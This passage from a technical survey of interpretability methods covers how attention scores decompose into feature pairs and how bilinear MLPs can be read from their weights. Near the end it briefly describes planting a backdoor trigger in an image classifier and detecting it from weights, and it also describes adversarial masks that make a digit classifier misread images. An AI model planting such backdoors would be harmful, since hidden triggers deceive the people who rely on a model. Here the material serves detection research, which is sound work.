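As before, token $x_i$ supplies the key, token $x'_j$ supplies the query, and $M$ combines the query and key matrices with the scaling factor, so that $s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x'_j$. A sparse autoencoder approximates each input as a sum of feature directions $d_m$, each multiplied by an activation $f_m$, plus a constant bias. The part it misses is the error. Multiplying out gives

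$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} f_m\, f'_n\,(d_m^\top M\, d_n) + \text{terms that contain a bias or an error}$$

The terms sum exactly to the score. With 50 active features on each side, plus a bias and an error, there are $52 \times 52 = 2{,}704$ of them, so the expansion is useful only if a few terms dominate.

In a simplified version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the second "Aunt" supplies the query and "Sally" supplies the key. Each token has two active features, with their activations in brackets. Each cell shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score.

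| | Key: "follows Aunt" (3) | Key: "person's name" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "this is Aunt" (2) | 6 | 0 |
| Query: "capitalized word" (1) | 0 | 0 |

The score is 6. It falls to 0 if we remove "this is Aunt" from the query or "follows Aunt" from the key. Neither feature adds anything when paired with the other token's remaining feature. Leave-one-out assigns 6 to each feature, the equal split in AttnLRP assigns 3 to each, and the table assigns the 6 to the pair.

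### Competition between tokens

A softmax weight depends on how a token's score compares with the others, so a large term in the table may not explain a large weight. Suppose a head attends over two tokens. One feature pair adds 4 to both scores, and another adds 3 to the first token's score only. The scores are then 7 and 4, which gives the first token a weight of 0.95. The pair that adds 4 is the larger term in the first token's score, but removing it from both scores leaves the weights unchanged. Removing the pair that adds 3 lowers the first token's weight to 0.5.

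In general, if a pair adds $c_k$ to the score of each token $k$, its effect on the weight of token $i$ is approximately

$$a_i\Big(c_i - \sum_k a_k c_k\Big)$$

The bracket compares what the pair adds to token $i$ with what it adds to the tokens on average.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) accounts for competition by computing a score for every pair of features in a dictionary and applying a softmax to each row. Each row shows how a query feature would divide its attention among all key features. In a real prompt, a head divides attention among tokens, each with many active features, so the table describes which features a head generally attends to but cannot explain a particular attention weight.

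### Anthropic's query-key attributions

In 2024, Ge and colleagues traced how individual sparse-autoencoder features form an attention score. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added the expansion of attention scores into pairs of features to Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had previously treated attention weights as fixed. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, replace the normalization before each head with a linear approximation, and list the terms of each score by size.

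A model has many heads, so they also need to know which scores to expand. For each connection in the graph, they compute a "head loading", the part of the connection that passes through a given head. If a source feature has activation $f_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target feature in the next layer has activation $f_t$ and direction $d_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$f_s\, f_t\,(d_t^\top W_h\, d_s)\; a_h$$

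Here $W_h$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $a_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. Heads with high loadings carried the information, and their query-key terms help explain why they attended where they did.

This calculation works only between neighboring layers. Across more layers, information can pass through several heads in a row, and the number of routes grows exponentially. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore use features at every layer instead of transcoders, which replace only the MLPs. The drawback is that credit no longer passes through the MLPs linearly, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt it was computed on.

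**Induction.** In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward searched both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. The scores of the earlier heads that linked "Sally" to the first "Aunt" came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key, so these heads did more than look one position back. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features, as described earlier, worked only when the researchers changed many heads at once. The researchers suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

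Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two matches raise the attention score. "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after Mary" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features on both sides interact with each other. The cross terms are small. Scores for single features would not show this structure. Suppose each match adds 3 to the score. A two-by-two table with query features as rows and key features as columns then has 3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A table with 1.5 in every cell has the same row and column totals. But if we remove the first query feature and the second key feature, the score falls to 0 in the first table and to 1.5 in the second.

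Given "The opposite of 'small' is" in French, the model predicts "grand". A few heads turn "small" features into "large" ones, and "opposite" features in the query help direct their attention. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect.

The earlier graph for the multiple-choice question about World War II did not show how the model chose option B. The new attributions show that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features in the key. The query's bias term produces this response in general, and features for answering a multiple-choice question strengthen it. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognizes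 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

In the most informative example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but answers "No" if the question says red. The graph traces both answers back to fairly similar features on "banana", so these features don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because different heads carry the information. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another when it doesn't. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second group's, while the interaction between "red" and "banana" does the reverse.

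Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in only the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23, through a feature for numbers that are five apart. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

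These interventions are good evidence that the features affect the model's answers through attention scores, but they cover a few chosen prompts and do not show how often the method succeeds.

The method also does not find competition between tokens automatically. It gives every token's terms, including the negative terms, but a person has to search them for the reasons a head gave other tokens little weight. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of rule that cannot be detected by analyzing one token pair: attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and a third token scores 0. B's weight is 0.02 when A is present and 0.98 when it is absent, although all the terms in B's score stay the same.

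Pairs of features also don't fully explain the effect of position. In models with rotary encoding, the matrix $M$ changes with the distance between two tokens, so part of the score depends on position rather than on features in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in induction for later work.

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further until its heads use few connections between tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with more interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs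 for Qwen3-1.7B. As with transcoders, the explanations may not hold for the original model.

### Directions from the query-key matrix

The query-key matrix itself supplies a shorter list of pairs. Its singular value decomposition writes $M$ as a sum of terms, each with one key direction $v_k$, one query direction $u_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_i)\,(u_k \cdot x'_j)$$

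Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so the table has entries only on its diagonal. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms. They require no trained dictionary and leave no error, but a direction may not correspond to a single concept.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to get both advantages by training features in pairs, so that each query feature could interact only with its own key feature. Some pairs were easy to interpret, such as one that matched surnames. But the researchers struggled to reproduce the model's attention patterns with a reasonable number of active pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, however many features they trained. The researchers suspect that many attention features need more than one direction on each side.

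Franco and Crovella (2024) found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that most of the 64 terms matter little for any given score. They discard the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, 1 and −2, the last three cancel, and 5 and 3 remain. In GPT-2 small, run on 256 indirect-object prompts, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Unrelated text gave similar results. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected if it compares whole tokens.

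To trace a circuit, they look for earlier heads that write along the remaining directions. The most frequent connections gave a set of heads with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69 against the circuit researchers had found by hand. About half of these heads were therefore not in the known circuit, though some may be real parts that the earlier study missed.

The interventions are more convincing. Franco and Crovella removed or doubled what an earlier head wrote along the selected directions. Removing it almost always made the model worse at the task, and doubling it made the model better. As a control, they made changes along the same number of the head's unused directions. The edits were very small, with a cosine similarity between the original and edited residual streams generally above 0.999.

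**ACC++.** This first method still chose terms by their size in the score, without considering other tokens. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present a successor, ACC++, that explains the attention weight itself. Each candidate cause, or signal, is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. If candidate $m$ adds $c_{mk}$ to the score of token $k$, its importance for the weight on token $i$ is

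$$R_m = \int_0^1 a_i(t)\Big(c_{mi} - \sum_k a_k(t)\,c_{mk}\Big)\,dt$$

where $a(t)$ holds the attention weights after multiplying all scores by $t$. This is Integrated Gradients with equal attention as the baseline. In the earlier example with scores of 7 and 4, the candidate that adds 4 to both tokens gets zero, and the one that adds 3 to the first token gets 0.45, the difference between the actual weight of 0.95 and the baseline of 0.5.

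ACC++ then removes the most important candidates one by one, recalculating the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. On English indirect-object prompts, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread equally, or 0.125 for 20 tokens. The removed candidates become connections in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the search on each attention head among their sources.

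This makes the circuits much smaller than those of a 2025 version, which used a linear approximation of attention. On indirect-object prompts, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small, from 354 to 147 for Pythia-160M, and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used a single direction. Precision and recall against the known circuits stayed about the same.

Removing the selected signals lowers the attention weight by construction, so that result is not an independent test. A separate experiment tested the signals independently by measuring performance on indirect objects. Removing or strengthening the signals changed performance substantially, while intervening on random signals had much weaker effects.

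ACC++ works from a single run on one prompt, so it can compare circuits between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they varied more with the wording. One GPT-2 head that copies the answer received different signals in the two groups. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item of a pair, but when it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of important heads would not show this difference, because the same head appears in both circuits.

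The size of the circuits depends on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues chose by looking at typical attention weights. A lower threshold gives larger circuits. Another limit is that ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but does not trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

### Contrastive covariances

If researchers already suspect what a head is matching, they can search for that feature directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys $k_+$ that match a query $q$ in the chosen feature with keys $k_-$ that do not:

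$$\Delta C = \mathrm{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathrm{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big]$$

They keep everything else the same on average, so other features cancel in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the feature's query and key directions, and the number of large singular values gives its dimension.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on small attention heads that they had trained to find an item by matching two hidden variables. The method recovered the right dimensions as long as the head had enough room for both variables. When it didn't have enough room, the head compressed them into shared directions, and the method could not separate the variables.

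They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. For heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits in a mixed list, each of five categories needed only one direction. Heads that answer questions such as which box contains the jam used two or three dimensions for the items' order and nine or ten for their identity.

To test these directions, the researchers swapped two tokens' coordinates along them and left the rest of the keys unchanged. Swapping the category coordinates moved much, but not all, of the attention to the other token. For the boxes, swapping either order or identity moved some attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect for categories and a negligible effect for boxes.

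The directions also divide each attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. The remainder, unlike a ranked list of the best terms, shows how much of the score the method leaves unexplained. If the two subspaces overlap, the division is not unique, because the shared part goes to whichever feature the researchers remove first. The main limitation is that researchers must choose the features in advance, so the method can only confirm matches they already suspect.

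### Attention and MLPs as the same lookup

Explaining a score is only one step toward explaining an output. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, published in May, extend the expansion to a whole model by treating attention layers and MLPs as the same operation:

$$\phi(S)\,U$$

Here $S$ contains scores, $\phi$ turns them into weights, and $U$ contains the values. In attention, $\phi$ is the softmax and the values come from tokens. In an ordinary MLP, the up projection computes the scores, $\phi$ is the activation function, and the rows of the down projection are the values. The method, UNPACK, starts from the output and divides credit first among the values, then among the earlier components that produced the scores. It repeats this until all credit reaches the input tokens. At each attention connection, the best-performing version splits credit equally among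 the query, key and value, whereas AttnLRP's equal splits give half to the value.

On 100 indirect-object prompts with GPT-2 small, this version ranked the correct name first among all tokens in 97% of cases, compared with 21% for a version that followed only the keys. Part of this success may reflect copying, since the correct answer appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore also explained the model's score for the wrong name, which appears twice. The first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second 7.3%. This fits the known circuit, in which the second mention causes the model to suppress that name. In control prompts with three different names, the third name received 23.9% of the credit for its own score. The first mention of the repeated name also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters.

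UNPACK also recovered the known routes between heads. For example, heads that suppress the repeated name were always among the 100 strongest influences on the queries of the heads that copy the answer. The ranking covered only attention heads after the first layer. Chen and colleagues warn that MLPs and early heads can otherwise get large scores because many paths pass through them.

In practice, the calculation does not conserve credit, because UNPACK never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute sizes. This keeps the shares stable when contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4, UNPACK divides by 7.2 instead of 1 and passes on only 14% of the credit. In a test on ten prompts, the correct name ranked above the second mention of the wrong name only half the time without this safeguard, but always did with a factor of 0.2 or more.

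Because tokens compete for attention, a component that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect on the attention weights. Chen and colleagues measure a component's influence on a head by the spread of its contributions across tokens, which is zero in this case. But when UNPACK passes credit backward, it divides the credit among components in proportion to their contributions to one token's score. In the example with scores of 7 and 4, the component that adds 4 to both scores would receive four sevenths of the credit passed to the components.

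The available interventions test the measure of influence, not the final token scores. On ordinary text, Chen and colleagues removed one component's output from the inputs of later attention layers or MLPs and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. Within each layer, the rank correlation between this drop and the measure of influence averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. The experiments included no gated MLPs, whose extra factor does not fit the simple lookup formula.

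### Interventions and readable labels

An intervention can confirm that a direction affects a head without confirming that the direction has been described correctly. Franco and Crovella, Franco and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic tests for finding the relevant directions, because they compared the effects with those of random changes. Lee and colleagues measured only attention, while the other two groups also measured the model's answers. Kamath and colleagues tested fewer prompts but also showed that changing particular features changes the answer in the expected way.

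The labels are often less certain. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each ACC++ signal from the text where it was strongest. A language-model judge then checked whether the description fit examples of such text and of random text. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones.

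| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of judge | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

For comparison, sparse-autoencoder features had a median accuracy of 0.76 in an earlier study. On Gemma, the median precision was 0.58, so for a typical signal, about four in ten examples the judge accepted were random text. "Interpretable" here means that a description is better than no description, and Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive.

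A label can also fit every example examined and still predict the wrong behavior. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested it did this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogues, using different features each time. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The "correct answer" explanation was right for the original prompt but covered only a small part of what the head does.

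Controlled inputs gave a clearer result for a third head, which attends to places that do not belong together. The test used 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, though one city was not. In 98% of them, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city. This happened because the country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere.

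The same idea partly explained a puzzling example in which "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. But replacing it with 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so much of the drop was not specific to Zambia. The fairer comparison is between 0.08 and 0.27, which still supports the explanation but shows a much smaller effect.

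## Reading bilinear layers from their weights

A gated MLP has nearly the same structure as an attention score. If we remove the nonlinearity from its gate, its hidden units compute

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

and the down projection stays as in SwiGLU. This is the bilinear MLP that achieved most of SwiGLU's gain in Shazeer's experiments. It only adds and multiplies, so researchers can work out what it computes from its weights, without running it on any data.

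### From products to signed squares

Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to hidden unit $a$. The unit computes

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top (w_a v_a^\top)\, x$$

Now choose an output to explain, such as the score for the digit 3. If each unit adds $c_a\, g_a(x)$ to this output, then

$$f(x) = x^\top B\, x, \qquad B = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

The entry $B_{ij}$ is the coefficient of $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j = x_j x_i$, only the sum $B_{ij} + B_{ji}$ affects the output. We can therefore replace $B$ with its symmetric part, $(B + B^\top)/2$. Exchanging $W$ and $V$ leaves this part unchanged, so either projection can be called the gate and the other the signal.

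A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and orthogonal eigenvectors $e_k$, which gives

$$f(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k \cdot x)^2$$

Each term is a square, and the sign of its eigenvalue determines whether it raises or lowers the output. With 512 dimensions, there are 512 terms, compared with 131,328 products of the form $x_i x_j$.

For the product $f = x_1 x_2$, the symmetric matrix is

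$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. This gives the identity used earlier for strongly active SwiGLU units:

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2}{4}$$

For the earlier gate of 0.9 and signal of 2, the two terms are 2.1025 and −0.3025, which sum to 1.8.

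This description is exact for every input and needs no baseline. But it describes a function of the whole input and does not determine each factor's share of the credit, because both squares contain both factors. Scoring each input by $x_i (Bx)_i$ gives scores that sum to the output, but these are the Integrated Gradients scores with a zero baseline, which again assign half of the product to each factor. The terms $B_{ij}x_i x_j$ assign credit to pairs of inputs instead.

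### Digits and clothing

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They computed the eigenvectors for each class and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For trousers, the leading eigenvector responds to the gap between the legs.

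Only a few eigenvectors matter for accuracy. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Networks trained from different random starting points also learned similar patterns, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 for their top eigenvectors.

The signed squares can explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive terms for 5, 6 and 8. The network still chose 5 because the negative terms lowered the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5.

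Training affects how readable the eigenvectors are. Without added noise, they concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding noise during training removed this pattern and made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

In one test with a known answer, a network had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Other researchers had worked out this rule from a conventional network, using several methods and knowledge of the data. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to that network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. The bilinear network had a single large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. The result is clear, but the task suits a bilinear layer unusually well, since $(e \cdot x)^2$ is large both when $x$ matches $e$ and when it matches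 the opposite of $e$.

**Adversarial masks.** Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design masks, which are patterns added to images to make the network misread digits. Adding an eigenvector directly could activate similar eigenvectors of other digits, so they calculated masks that have a dot product of 1 with one chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other leading ones. This required no training and no runs of the network. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than shuffled versions of them did, and the network answered "3" more often.

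For a network trained without noise, the mask works even when restricted to the outer edge of the image, where fewer than 1% of examples have any ink. These interventions confirm that the network uses the patterns in its eigenvectors, including the ones it learned by overfitting.

**Removing one term.** Because the terms add up, one can subtract $\lambda_k e_k e_k^\top$ from $B$ without changing the others. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that training can keep such components separate too. In their model of training, each component's coefficient $c_i$ approaches its target $s_i$ independently:

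$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent component $i$. The derivation assumes that the learned components align with the target's and that the loss compares the two matrices directly, but training on ordinary data doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Language models

The interesting outputs of a language model's middle layer are less obvious than the ten scores of a digit classifier. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on the model's activations, so this part of the analysis depends on data as well as weights.

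The main example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature raises the scores of words such as "good" when a negation like "not" appears in a negative context. In this feature's matrix, features for negation interact strongly with features for negative sentiment, while features of the same kind interact only weakly with each other.

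The matrix has two prominent eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the eigenvalues $\pm\tfrac12$ for the product $x_1 x_2$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their squared activations cancel when weighted by the eigenvalues. When a negation is also present, the positive term is larger. The sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit.

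They also tested many features in this model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On only the tokens where a feature was active, a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained.

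The result also depends on the autoencoder. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of the autoencoder's quality barely improved. The number of important eigenvectors is therefore low partly because of the chosen features.

A single eigenvector can represent more than one concept. In a one-layer model, Pearce and colleagues examined what makes "swim" more likely than other verbs. One eigenvector responded to animals that live in water, and one with a negative eigenvalue responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles. But the strongest positive eigenvector responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, since "swim" can also begin "swimsuit". Eigenvectors may also not match the concepts a model uses because they must be orthogonal, and the concepts need not be.

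### The cost of removing the nonlinearity

The exact description is useful only if people are willing to train bilinear models. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compared several gates on images and children's stories. The table combines its results with those of Pearce and colleagues. Loss and perplexity measure prediction errors, so lower is better.

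| Test | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, loss after equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 | Pearce and colleagues |
| Stories, loss after equal training time | 1.337 | 1.336 | same |
| Stories, perplexity | 7.80 | 7.73 | Abohwo and Mosen |
| Digits, accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | same |
| Clothing, accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% | same |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss on stories, but each training step took longer. The largest gap in the table is on clothing.

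Abohwo and Mosen propose a compromise called SQS. They replace the gate's value $z$ with

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z - c\,\mathrm{sign}(z)}{1 + \lambda |z|}, \qquad c = 0.01,\ \lambda = 0.5$$

SQS reached 86.2% on clothing and a perplexity of 7.63 on stories, better than SwiGLU. Its most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. However, the SQS layer is not a quadratic form, so its eigenvectors describe it only approximately. At $z = 2$, for example, $\sigma(z)$ is 0.995, about half the value a bilinear gate would give.

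Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, tested larger models, with about 500 million parameters, and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well. This is the best evidence so far that the performance loss from using bilinear layers stays small as models grow, but these models are far smaller than current frontier models.

### Several layers and attention

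A second bilinear layer multiplies outputs of the first, which are already quadratic, so its output is a polynomial of degree 4. After $L$ layers the degree is $2^L$. Each layer still has eigenvectors, but connecting them across layers takes much more computation as layers are added. Pearce and colleagues treated every second-layer eigenvector as an output of the first layer and decomposed it again. With 300 dimensions, this gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit for two layers, and up to 27 million for three.

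*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by analyzing all layers together. Its algorithm first rewrites the layers so that each layer's outputs are orthogonal. It then calculates from the weights how much each direction between two layers matters for the network's final output, and removes the least important directions.

The method was tested on a three-layer network that read house numbers in photographs with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not lower accuracy. By one measure, 2 to 13 dimensions mattered between layers, whereas decomposing each layer separately gave 83 to 229. So directions that look important within one layer can have little effect on the output.

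This network has degree 8, but its first two layers were nearly linear. Each layer also receives a constant input of 1, which lets it pass on single inputs without multiplying them together, and interactions with this constant made up about 90% of the weight in those two layers. The last layer's eigenvectors could therefore be traced back to readable images of digits. This shortcut may fail in networks whose early layers multiply inputs together more.

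The bilinear networks were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. The algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the layer width, so layers 16 times as wide would take about 65,000 times as long.

**Bilinear attention.** To include attention, researchers have to replace the softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two attention scores, each with its own queries and keys, and uses the product as the attention weight. Each score has degree 2 and the value has degree 1, so the output has degree 5. Without a softmax, the weight on one token no longer depends on the other tokens' scores, a dependence that complicated the analysis of attention scores.

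They use this form to compare two networks directly from their weights. Their measure is 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. For partial matches, it is the average agreement between the networks' outputs on normally distributed inputs.

In one test, researchers continued training a bilinear network on house numbers but labeled every image that contained a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and the network still classified 81% of clean test images correctly. They then compared saved versions of the network from before and after the change, measuring how much more similar versions were within each group than across the two groups. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.24 for the weight-based measure, and 0.43 for the part of the weights that produces the score for 9. It was largest, at 0.62, for outputs on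 images with the diamond, but that comparison requires knowing the trigger.

The measure also showed distinct stages in the training of a two-layer attention-only language model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are more convincing at detecting changes than at attributing them to particular components.

Replacing the softmax hurts performance more than replacing SwiGLU does. Riggs's bilinear-attention models needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, even with 10% more parameters. In models about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings favored softmax attention, and estimates that bilinear attention is actually anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better.

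**Normalization.** Most transformers normalize the input of each MLP, which breaks the exact form. If a layer divides $x$ by its root-mean-square size $r$, the bilinear MLP computes

$$f(x) = \frac{x^\top B\, x}{r^2}$$

and $r$ depends on $x$. For a single token, this divides every eigenvector's term by the same number, so their relative sizes stay correct. Across layers the problem is harder, because $r$ changes from token to token and the residual connection carries $x$ past the MLP without this factor. Dooms and colleagues avoided the problem by using one average scale for all inputs, which they merged into the weights after training.

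### Converting trained SwiGLU layers

Most deployed language models use SwiGLU or similar gates, so these exact results do not apply to them directly. One option is to convert a SwiGLU model by lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in the gate function $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$. The function is SiLU when $\beta = 1$ and $z/2$ when $\beta = 0$, so this makes each SwiGLU layer bilinear.

Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model originally trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU and received the same extra training, or about 5% higher in perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training ended. In their earlier experiment, setting $\beta$ to zero immediately had worked as well as lowering it gradually.

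Conversion therefore takes little compute, but the experiment measured only the loss. As with transcoders, explanations of the converted layers may not hold for the original ones.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and approximate its layers with polynomials. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming the inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. The formulas cover both ordinary and gated MLPs.

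For a single SwiGLU unit, let the gate's input $g$ and the up branch's output $u$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best quadratic approximation is then

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u \approx \tfrac12\, g u + 0.207\,u$$

The approximation explains 82% of the variance. At $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the values in the earlier worked example, it gives 3.62 instead of 5.28. An approximation that is good on average can therefore be far off for strongly active units, which are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

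Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classified digits. A quadratic approximation explained more than 95% of the variance in its outputs. They also used a linear approximation to find ten directions in the images that should matter most. Removing four of them cut the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear approximation had therefore found features the network relied on.

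They left transformers to future work, and the size of the calculation is an obstacle. Even for images of 784 pixels, a quadratic has 307,720 second-degree terms, and fitting it exactly to realistic inputs would require a matrix with about 95 billion entries. Instead, they started from a simpler input distribution and adjusted the result by further training.

*TensorLens*, described in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), writes a complete standard transformer, including attention, MLPs and normalization, as one linear operation on the input tokens. This operation is different for every input, so *TensorLens*, like methods that freeze gates and attention weights, does not show how the tokens determined the operation.

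Quadratic forms can also describe a standard model's activations. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder whose features have the form $x^\top B_i\, x$ and apply it to the language model Qwen 3.5. One feature is positive for "for example" and "for instance" and negative for other uses of "for". Such features can capture curved or multi-dimensional patterns that a single direction would miss, but they cannot distinguish $x$ from $-x$. They describe what the model represents at one layer but not how its SwiGLU products computed it.
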